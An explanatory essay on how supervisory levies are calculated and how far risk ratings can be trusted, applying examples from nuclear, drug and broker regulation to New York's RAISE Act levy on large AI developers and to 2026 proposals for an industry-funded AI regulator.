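# Industry-funded supervision of AI developers: how levies are set and whether risk ratings can be trusted

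## How regulators charge the firms they supervise

A supervisory levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that pays for the officials who oversee them. The usual term in American statutes is "assessment". Banks, credit unions and operators of nuclear power stations in the United States pay one, and New York has passed a law imposing one on the largest AI developers. Some regulators charge by size alone. Others also charge firms more if they consider them riskier, which gives firms a financial interest in how risky the regulator thinks they are.

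Supervision is narrower than regulation, which can be just a law that the courts enforce. Supervisors oversee firms continuously, can demand information from them, and have discretion over how to act on what they learn. The model comes from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff, look at new products before launch and require changes when something worries them. They may summarise their view in a supervisory rating, which grades the firm's riskiness or the quality of its risk management. US bank supervisors use a scale known as CAMELS, which runs from 1 (the best) to 5. All this takes a lot of skilled labour, which has to be funded.

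### Taxes, fees and levies

A government can fund supervision from general taxation, charge individual firms for services they receive (such as the review of a licence application), or charge the whole industry. The Australian Department of Finance, in its *Australian Government Cost Recovery Policy*, classes an industry levy as a tax that the government earmarks for work on the group that pays it. Revenue should match the cost of that work over a reasonable period, and an agency may not systematically collect more than it spends. The US Congress distinguishes such charges from taxes but similarly requires a reasonable connection between the payers and the agency that gets the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*.

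The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied ten regulatory fees at six agencies for *Federal User Fees* (2015) and found that agencies collect many such fees from an entire industry at regular intervals. This gives the agency a steady income, but it cannot simply withhold a service until the customer pays. The *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body, notes that in many American schemes the periodic payments cover all or nearly all of the cost of regulating the payers.

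The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, draws on all three sources. Its budget for 2026 is $971.5 million. According to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), taxpayers cover $152.6 million, fees for particular services are expected to bring in $188.2 million at a standard rate of $337 an hour, and annual fees recover $630.6 million. Each of the 95 operating reactors owes $5.554 million in annual fees.

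Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a similar mixture of fees since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. For fiscal year 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and an annual fee of $416,857 for each eligible approved product. The agency calculates these fees from a revenue target. For 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) started from a total of about $1.556 billion, assigned 20% to application fees and 80% to annual fees, and set the application fee by assuming that about 66 full-price applications would arrive.

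The drug application fee is a share of a fixed total rather than the price of a service, so each application would cost more if the FDA expected fewer of them.

### Dividing a fixed bill

Most levies rest on one piece of arithmetic. Let the total to recover be B, and give each firm i a weight w_i. The firm then pays

B × w_i / Σw

where Σw is the sum of every firm's weight. This is the firm's pro rata share. The quantity that supplies the weights is the charging base: revenue, assets, number of users, computing power or anything else the regulator can count. American reactors have the simplest base possible, since every reactor has a weight of one and the formula reduces to $527.6 million divided by 95. Nobody can hide a reactor. The same regulator splits a much smaller cost, $3.258 million for work on low-level radioactive waste, by the volume of waste that different kinds of licensee send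 for disposal, and on that base reactors bear 91.4%.

Revenue and computing power are easier to understate than the number of reactors a firm operates. Suppose a hypothetical industry has three firms with revenues of $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, and its regulator needs $10 million, or 1% of their combined revenue. Suppose also that the largest firm, X, reports only $400 million.

| | Everyone honest | X understates, fixed total of $10m | X understates, fixed rate of 1% |
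|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X pays | $5.00m | $4.44m | $4.00m |
| Firm Y pays | $3.00m | $3.33m | $3.00m |
| Firm Z pays | $2.00m | $2.22m | $2.00m |
| Regulator receives | $10.00m | $10.00m | $9.00m |

If X understates its figures under a fixed total, its rivals make up the difference and the regulator loses nothing. The rivals have a reason to complain but will seldom see X's figures, while the regulator can see them but has no budget of its own at stake. Under a fixed rate, the regulator bears the whole loss, so it has a motive to check. X also saves more under a fixed rate ($1 million against $0.56 million), because under a fixed total it still pays its share of the shortfall it creates. For a small understatement under a fixed total, the saving per dollar hidden is (B/Σw) × (1 − s), where s is X's own share of the bill. If all three firms understate by the same proportion, a fixed total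 leaves every bill unchanged, whereas a fixed rate reduces the regulator's income.

Legitimate changes in who pays affect the bills in the same way. When the Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the operating reactors, their number rose from 94 to 95. If the $527.6 million had been split among 94 reactors, each would have owed about $59,000 more.

The regulator can charge for risk by raising a firm's weight or by adding a surcharge to its levy. If a poor rating raises X's weight by half, from 500 to 750, X's bill rises by only a fifth, to $6 million, and Y and Z pay less. If the regulator instead adds a 50% surcharge to X's ordinary levy, X pays $7.5 million. Unless the regulator returns the extra $2.5 million to the industry, it earns more by rating firms harshly.

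### Why charge a riskier firm more?

One reason to charge riskier firms more is that they take more work to supervise. On this view, the extra charge should cover the cost of the additional supervision and no more. The Australian Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?* limits fees for individual firms to the efficient cost that each firm causes. An hourly rate ties the charge to the extra work almost automatically. If a developer needed 2,000 extra hours of attention at the nuclear rate of $337 an hour, it would owe an additional $674,000.

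Another reason is that a riskier firm may cause larger losses, which someone else has agreed to cover. The charge is then an insurance premium, and it should rise with the insurer's expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the payout. If the same developer's practices added one in a thousand to the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim, its premium should go up by $10 million, regardless of what the supervisors' time costs. This reason doesn't apply to a regulator that will never pay a claim, because it has no expected loss to charge for.

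A regulator can also use a charge to deter firms from taking risks. The textbook charge equals the harm that the firm's risk imposes on everyone else, insured or not, so the firm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If the total harm in the example were $30 billion, the deterrent charge would be $30 million, about 45 times the bill for extra hours. The charge would also have to fall promptly when the firm became safer, or it would give the firm no reason to improve.

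These sums are invented, but gaps of that size are realistic where accidents are rare and very costly. A levy set to cover a supervisor's payroll will usually be far too small to deter anything. Raising it enough to deter creates another problem, because it increases the reward for looking safe as much as the reward for being safe.

Three questions therefore apply to any scheme in which a firm's rating affects what it pays. The first is whether the rating measures risk. A grade for the quality of a firm's procedures may have little to do with its chance of disaster, and when disasters are rare, this can go unnoticed for years. The second is whether the rater is independent of the firm, since a regulator may depend on the firms it rates for income, information or its staff's next jobs. The third is whether firms report honestly. Misreporting here means giving a regulator figures that understate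 size, risk or harm, whether by lying, leaving things out or choosing whichever permitted method gives the lowest number. A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail the others; for example, an incorruptible rater that uses a bad measure will still charge firms the wrong amounts.

### The case for supervising AI developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, makes the fullest argument for bringing this model to AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published his summary of the argument. Wills argues that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that many of the gravest risks are still speculative. But a government that waits will have neither the knowledge nor the staff to act when it needs to. Supervision, in his view, lets officials watch and learn about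 the industry, and hold off on rigid rules until they have evidence.

Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a set threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports on activities, safety measures and test results, and could then request more information, read documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practice among developers. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced capabilities that a developer was using internally, which public rules about released products would not reveal.

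In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the hardest to be sure of, because it depends on hiring people who can follow what the developers are doing.

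Bennett, a former academic philosopher who now works on AI governance, later argued for a more intensive version, "dedicated continuous supervision". It is continuous because information flows all the time, with no fixed inspection dates for a firm to prepare for, and dedicated because the same officials stay with a company long enough to understand it. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. One reason for this approach is that firms can game a requirement most easily when they know in advance what the regulator will ask for. Another is that safety testing tends to cluster around product releases, while some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, to do its own AI research.

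Such teams are expensive, and Bennett accepts that they make sense only where accidents could be very damaging and there are few firms. Frontier AI meets both conditions, with perhaps three to six American companies at the leading edge. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate and its figure of 1,481 productive hours a year, one staff member costs about $500,000 a year, including overheads. Teams of 20 at each of five developers would therefore cost roughly $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer if they split it equally. AI specialists may well cost more than nuclear engineers, but companies of this size could still afford the teams.

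But a levy is less stable when few firms pay it. If one of five equal payers left, the bills of the other four would rise by a quarter, whereas adding or removing one nuclear reactor changes the bills for the others by about 1%. Each of the five developers would also supply a fifth of its regulator's income.

Bennett also concedes that banking and nuclear power have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core, and that AI has none. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules, which seems right. But it weakens the case for risk-based charges, because an official with discretion can act on a well-founded suspicion but can't calculate a charge from one.

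### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees above those of the public. Wills worries about a mild form, in which supervisors become too deferential, and thinks the danger is greatest where firms can pay far higher salaries than the state. Bennett considers capture the one problem that supervision tends to make worse than other kinds of regulation do. Supervisors have wide discretion, work largely in confidence, and spend their days among the people they oversee. Some will hope to work for the firm, and others will come to share the views of its staff.

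*Send Them In*, a 2026 commentary by Leicht, proposes that independent evaluators, rather than government staff, work inside AI companies under a government mandate, partly because these evaluators already get on with the companies' safety teams. Leicht admits that the same rapport could make them less adversarial. Leicht hopes they will grow tougher once the companies can no longer choose whether to admit them, but still wants the government to oversee them and calls the problem open.

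The standard remedies, which Wills collected and Bennett would borrow, include moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before they can work for a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several firms at once. All of them concern people and procedures rather than funding. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a private, industry-funded rule-making body under a government agency, and cites as a benefit of that funding that the body could pay market wages, free of government salary limits. This would narrow the pay gap that troubles Wills, but it would also make the staff's wages depend on the firms they judge.

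GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) raises the same concern about regulatory fees in general: an agency may appear to favour a business because of what that business pays. GAO advises agencies to publish how they calculate and spend the fees, and to let the public as well as the payers comment on them. How much leverage the payers have depends on who controls the total. Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and the commission then divides the bill, so a dissatisfied reactor owner cannot cut the budget by withdrawing its support. The FDA is more exposed because its power to charge drug companies lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. In the discussions before one such renewal, the agency and the industry agreed on the process for adjusting the fees to the agency's workload.

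## New York's levy on large AI developers

New York created its levy in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment that settled its final form on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large AI developers will have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The levy they pay will fund the officials who administer these requirements.

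Those officials work in the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has long charged the firms it regulates, and it told the state legislature in testimony that these assessments fund it fully, with no money from the state's General Fund. It oversees more than 3,000 institutions. The AI levy extends the same funding model to an industry with perhaps half a dozen payers.

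### What the law requires

The levy is in section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A large frontier developer, even one headquartered in another state, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its "required share". Section 1420 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

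The disclosure statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. The statutory list does not include revenue or computing power, but DIGIT may require any information beyond the list. DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so each payer will know who else pays the levy.

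Section 1428 creates the charge in a single sentence. The department assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the operating expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report safety incidents and publish basic information about new models, and members of the public may submit incident reports. Large developers pay for the handling of all this, as well as for their own supervision.

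After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one. It can also demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed" from a company that files nothing, files falsely or pays late. It is unclear whether this amount is the debt itself or an additional penalty that would double the bill. Under section 1427, the Attorney General can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes certain misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety plan. A court would have to decide whether they also apply to a false figure in a disclosure statement.

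Payment is a condition of operating in the state, so a company that refused to pay would in principle be operating its models unlawfully. It is uncertain how the state would respond. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that when the state opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

### No published price

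A month before the law takes effect, developers apparently still don't know how much they must pay. The state's September 2026 announcement listed paying assessments among developers' duties, according to a local radio station's report, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, tells companies to put assessments in their filing calendars. Neither source gives a formula, a budget for DIGIT or the amount of a first bill, nor does the account in The Paypers.

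The delay is not unusual for this department. The legislature's last comparable instruction, to charge virtual currency firms, took effect on 30 June 2022, and the department's formula followed just under ten months later, on 19 April 2023. The same interval, counted from the signing of the RAISE amendment, would end in mid-January 2027.

DIGIT's budget is hard to guess from its staffing. In September the state announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. More hires were planned, and department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cost of about $500,000 per staff member, an office of 20 would cost $10 million a year, though state employees may well cost less. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will also evaluate advanced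 AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. If the centre pays for those reviews itself, the levy can be smaller, but who the donors are then matters as much to the reviews' independence as who pays the levy, and The Paypers does not name the donors.

### What the law leaves open

Section 1428 does not specify what a developer's pro rata share is proportional to. In the formula B × w_i / Σw, the legislature has set B as the cost of administering the Act but has not defined the weights. DIGIT could weight developers equally, or by revenue, users in New York, computing power or the hours its staff spend on each. It will presumably set the weights using its general power to make rules under the Act.

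The law also contains no supervisory rating or surcharge, so a reckless developer would pay the same as a careful one with the same weight. DIGIT might be able to account for risk indirectly by using supervisory hours as the weights, if dangerous developers took up more of its time. It could do little more, because the levy may only cover administrative costs.

### The formula for virtual currency firms

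The department's rule for virtual currency businesses is the most likely model for the AI levy. New York began licensing these firms in 2015 but had no power to charge them for supervision until 2022, according to *Section 102.1* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. The firms paid a $5,000 application fee, and because assessments fund the department, banks and insurers presumably covered the rest of the cost of supervising them for those seven years. In the RAISE Act, by contrast, the legislature created AI developers' duties and the levy together.

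Under *Section 102.2* of the same code, the calculation starts with the hours staff spend during the year on ongoing supervision, which covers monitoring firms, processing licence changes and answering inquiries. The department multiplies these hours by an hourly rate made up of average pay and benefits plus an overhead multiplier that the superintendent chooses.

It then allocates half of the hours by custody, meaning the dollar value of the virtual currency that a firm holds for customers, averaged over four quarter-ends. It allocates the other half by the number of transactions the firm made in New York in the previous calendar year. On each measure, the department classes every firm as small, medium or large. The small firms together bear 5% of the total hours, the medium firms 15% and the large firms 30%, and firms in the same tier split their tier's hours equally. One passage in the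 rule applies these percentages to only half of the hours, but they must refer to the total, because they add up to 50% for each of the two measures.

A firm's hours multiplied by the hourly rate give its "supervisory component". The department adds up these components, subtracts them from its total cost and divides the remainder equally among all licensees, which gives the "regulatory component". Written out, a firm's bill is

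R × H × (c/n_c + t/n_t) + (T − S)/N

where R is the hourly rate, H the total supervisory hours, c and t the percentages for the firm's custody and transaction tiers, and n_c and n_t the number of firms in each of those tiers. T is the department's total cost, S the sum of all the supervisory components and N the number of licensees.

Firms pay in four quarterly instalments, each about 25% of the expected annual amount. Under Section 102.3, a fifth bill after the year ends adjusts the total to match the department's actual spending. Because that spending determines the total, a firm that understates its size shifts part of its bill to its competitors.

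According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the department places firms in tiers based on the totals they report themselves, and it declined requests for an appeals process. It did agree to review the tier boundaries every year, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023). It also posts charts of the yearly calculations, including one for 2026–27, according to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*.

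Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023), in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, objected that the formula treats size as a stand-in for complexity. A large, simple business may need less attention than a small, unusual one. They also found the bills hard to predict, because they depend heavily on the superintendent's choice of multiplier and overheads. And because the custody measure counts customers everywhere, a firm with little business in New York can land in the large tier. AI developers could make the same complaints. For example, a new company with an unfamiliar training method may take up more of DIGIT's time than an established one with a hundred times its revenue.

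One part of the virtual currency rule ties charges to a firm's conduct. Section 102.6 lets the department bill a firm for the cost of a particular investigation, including an outside contractor's fees. In deciding whether to do so, the superintendent considers how serious any violations might be and how far the firm tried to cover them up. If DIGIT adopted a similar rule, it could hire specialists to examine one developer's model and bill that developer. The charge would still be limited to the cost of the work, but it would make concealment more expensive, which none of the other elements does.

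### Five developers and one bill

Suppose DIGIT needs $10 million a year from five developers, whose revenues range from $50 billion to $1 billion. For the tiers, assume it replaces custody with computing power and transactions with the number of users in New York. Supervisory hours cost $6 million of the budget, and everything else costs $4 million. Developers A and B are large on both measures, C is medium, and D and E are small.

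| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50bn | $2.0m | $5.0m | $2.6m |
| B | $30bn | $2.0m | $3.0m | $2.6m |
| C | $15bn | $2.0m | $1.5m | $2.6m |
| D | $4bn | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.1m |
| E | $1bn | $2.0m | $0.1m | $1.1m |
| Total | $100bn | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |

A and B do best with equal shares, while C, D and E would prefer shares based on revenue. An equal split also creates a sharp jump in what developers owe at the revenue threshold. A developer with revenue of $499 million would owe nothing, and one with $501 million would owe $2 million.

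Tiers treat C badly. It pays as much as A, which has more than three times its revenue, because A and B split the large tier's share of the hours while C bears the medium tier's share alone. If C grew enough to count as large, its bill would fall to $2.36 million. Three developers would then divide the large tier's hours, and the formula would spread the cost of the empty medium tier across all five, raising the bills of D and E to $1.46 million each. An industry with many firms in every tier would seldom produce such results, but with five payers, DIGIT would have to redraw the boundaries almost every time a developer crossed one.

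If the levy is based on revenue, DIGIT also has to decide whose revenue to count. The Act includes affiliates when it decides whether a developer is large. Suppose C belongs to a conglomerate with total revenue of $300 billion, and DIGIT uses that figure for the levy as well. C's bill would rise from $1.5 million to $7.8 million, and A's would fall from $5 million to $1.3 million, even though neither company's AI models had changed. Companies that make only AI would welcome this, and conglomerates would ask DIGIT to count only AI revenue. But the conglomerates would supply that figure themselves, and it would depend on how they chose to attribute sales of phones, advertising or cloud services that contain some AI.

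The scope for misreporting also depends on the method. With equal shares, a registered developer has nothing to understate. With tiers, a developer near a boundary can save a lot by slightly understating its figures. If B were only just large on both measures and reported itself as medium, it would save $900,000 and A would pay $1.8 million more. A full year of DIGIT's daily fines comes to $365,000, less than half of B's saving, so the deterrent would depend heavily on whether the "amount equal to the assessments owed" is charged in addition to the debt.

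Still, $900,000 is 0.003% of B's revenue, and few companies that size would risk a scandal for it. A developer has much more to gain from misreporting the figure that determines whether the Act applies to its model, because the Act's duties and possible penalties would cost far more than the levy.

### Does computing power catch the right developers?

Section 1420 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then refine the model with further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. All of these stages count towards the threshold.

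On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the later stages might have pushed many of these models over New York's threshold.

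New York is right to count the later stages of training. Kaplan's data show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical results from pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But even when every stage is counted, most of Anthropic's recent models fall below the threshold.

Anthropic will almost certainly have to pay the levy anyway, because a single model above the line is enough and "most" implies exceptions. One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26, and The Paypers names Anthropic among the companies that must register. Since the levy falls on developers rather than models, the number of Anthropic's models above the line wouldn't affect what it owes under an equal or revenue-based split.

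The levy pays for supervision of frontier models, which are the subject of all incident reports, risk assessments and transparency reports under the Act. If releases follow the 2026 pattern, a developer could pay its full share but owe DIGIT no incident reports about most of the models it released that year. McCandlish gave the real example of an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident escaped regulation because the rules relied only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

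A company that never trained a model above the threshold would owe nothing, however high its revenue or capable its models. A company that already pays the levy might also be able to stop. The Act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, so a developer that retired its biggest models and kept equally good smaller ones could argue that it no longer had to register. Better algorithms make it easier every year for smaller models to match bigger ones. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms, and expects that progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

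The way computing power is counted leaves developers some choice. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If an update adds another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. If the developer instead trains a replacement from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, the count restarts and the replacement stays below the threshold. The definition also does not specify whether to include the computing power used by one model to write training material for another. A developer could choose the favourable option each time without reporting anything false.

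Outsiders would struggle to check AI companies' training figures, which the companies keep secret for competitive reasons. According to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures. DIGIT would need access to internal records, but the list of items for the disclosure statement does not include any.

Computing power is a poor trigger for the levy and would be an even worse basis for setting the amount, because a trigger only has to sort models into two groups, while a charging base has to be accurate for every payer. It would also favor efficient developers. If two developers had equally dangerous models, but one had trained its model with a third of the operations, that developer would pay a third as much. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, so it might well pay less. Revenue also has little to do with danger, but auditors check it.

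Advocates of computing thresholds intended them to play a smaller role than this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use them as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, update them, and combine them with other measures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

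Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended the lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models in the United States too. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. DIGIT probably cannot make the change by itself, because the legislature wrote 10^26 into the Act, but it can recommend an amendment in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028.

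## Plans for an industry-funded AI regulator in the United States

New York's levy will pay for one state's office, but during 2026 the Treasury secretary, the head of Google DeepMind and a member of Congress each proposed or supported a plan for national regulation of AI. The most common model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, not-for-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation. Brokerages have to be members, and they pay for it and help run it under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

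### How brokers pay for FINRA

FINRA receives no taxpayer money. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million for the year. Of this, $1,089 million comes from regulatory fees, which members owe simply for being in business. Another $420 million comes from charges for particular services, such as registering staff, and $114 million from contract work, mostly for stock exchanges.

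Three regulatory fees provide most of the money. The Gross Income Assessment depends on a firm's revenue in the previous year, the Trading Activity Fee on the securities it sells, and the Personnel Assessment on how many licensed brokers it has at the end of the year. FINRA explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024) that it chose these bases because it considers a firm's size, trading and staff the main drivers of the cost of regulating it.

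The Gross Income Assessment works like an income tax with seven bands. In 2026 a broker pays a flat $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue and 0.1827% on the next $24 million. The rate peaks at 0.3909% between $25 million and $50 million, falls to 0.0549% between $100 million and $5 billion, and rises to 0.1286% above $25 billion. A broker with revenue of $50 million owes about $143,000 (0.29% of revenue), while one with $30 billion owes about $21.2 million (0.07%).

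That $21.2 million is only 1.3% of FINRA's expected revenue. Even a giant brokerage has little financial influence over its regulator because so many others also fund it.

FINRA fixes these rates in advance, so its income rises and falls with the markets. If a firm understated its revenue, FINRA would lose money, but the firm's competitors would not pay more. When income exceeds spending, the board can return some of it, as it did with $50 million in 2025 and $100 million in March 2026. FINRA also aims to hold at least a year's expenditure in reserve, so it could outlast a long dispute with its members. The reserve originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange.

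None of the three fees rises with a firm's riskiness. FINRA concedes that a firm's size doesn't always match the cost of supervising it, since an unusual trading pattern may need a lot of attention even at low volume, but it told the SEC that setting a separate price for each member was not feasible. It also keeps fines out of its operating budget. It sets no target for them, ignores them when deciding staff pay, and needs the approval of its board or the board's finance committee to spend them. This removes the temptation, described earlier, to judge firms harshly in order to earn more.

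FINRA's board approves its budget. FINRA files fee changes with the SEC, and they take effect as soon as the SEC receives them. In 2024, FINRA filed increases this way that should raise an extra $450 million a year by 2029. The SEC can still suspend a change afterwards. According to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change*, it suspended two other FINRA fee proposals in February 2024, and FINRA withdrew them that September.

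Who sits on the board therefore matters a great deal. FINRA's board has 11 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for its chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker, and the by-law in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires them to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors by size class, and the largest firms fill only three of those seats.

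But the 11 public governors make up only half of the 22-member board, so they cannot win a vote if everyone else opposes them. The whole board, including its industry members, also appoints them. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, warns that public governors who share the industry's outlook may provide only a veneer of investor protection. Two of the current 11 are former executives of the securities firms Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler. They may be excellent governors, but the rule evidently checks only for current business ties, not for sympathy with the industry.

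### The AI plans of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. It proposes a new standards body to which AI companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis expects the body to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. He does not say what the charges would be based on, how they would be calculated, or where the rest of the money would come from. While participation was voluntary, the body could hardly bill a company that had not joined.

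Google had already called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes the FARO as a private body under a federal agency with a final veto. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The industry would fund the FARO, but Google gives no formula for dividing the cost. Until the FARO had agreed technical standards, developers could also hire outside auditors to check each year that they had followed their own safety procedures. Paying an auditor directly would give a developer far more influence than contributing to the FARO, because the developer could hire a different auditor the next year.

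In both plans, the main argument for industry funding is that it would help the regulator hire good people. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, repeated the point about market salaries in an interview, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). But a regulator's funding source doesn't determine what it can pay its staff. Reactor owners pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its staff are still civil servants. Being a private body would free an AI regulator from government pay scales, whoever funded it.

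Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a very different plan on 1 October. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and seek reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Charter fees would fund the authority, which would also manage federal testing and oversee compliance.

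The act is so far a framework rather than a bill, and it does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet count the companies that would pay. If companies paid only on receiving or renewing a charter, most of the authority's income could arrive in one year out of ten, but it would have to pay its inspectors every year. An annual fee would avoid this, but it would need a basis for calculating what each company owes. The $1 billion threshold would be a poor basis for private companies, because their valuations depend on what investors last agreed to pay.

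None of these plans links what a company pays to how dangerous its models are, and that includes the most detailed one, by the lawyer Mark Thomas.

### A charge on computing

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation whose members would be the developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Its funding, however, would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The organisation would set its own budget, subject to approval by the government agency supervising it. Congress would set upper and lower limits in law, as percentages of spending on computing.

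If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing in the United States and the new body needed $300 million a year, the charge would be 0.1%. Half of the budget would pay for 150 engineers at about $1 million each, Thomas's benchmark for their annual pay, and half for test computing, other staff and offices. The table compares Thomas's charge with a levy that raises the same total from five frontier developers alone, in proportion to their computing bills. It assumes that the five buy a third of the computing, that the largest, A, buys $40 billion of it, and that providers pass on the whole cost.

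| | Spending on computing | Levy on developers only | Thomas's charge | Thomas's charge if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $40bn | $120m | $40m | $0 |
| Four other developers | $60bn | $180m | $60m | $69m |
| All other customers | $200bn | $0 | $200m | $231m |
| Total | $300bn | $300m | $300m | $300m |

If A left under the developers-only levy, the other four would have to pay two-thirds more to maintain the budget. Under Thomas's charge, everyone else would pay about 15% more, with the rate rising from 0.1% to 0.115%. If all five developers left, a rate of 0.15% would still raise $300 million. A also gets no separate bill that it could refuse to pay, because the charge is included in the price of computing. Thomas's scheme would spread the cost almost as widely as FINRA does, even though the industry has only a handful of leading firms.

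A floor of 0.05% and a ceiling of 0.2% would keep the body's budget between $150 million and $600 million. A government that disliked AI regulation could refuse to approve $300 million, but it could not cut the budget by more than half without going back to Congress. Because the limits are percentages, they would also rise as the industry grew. If spending on computing doubled, the floor would become $300 million, even if the body's work had not doubled.

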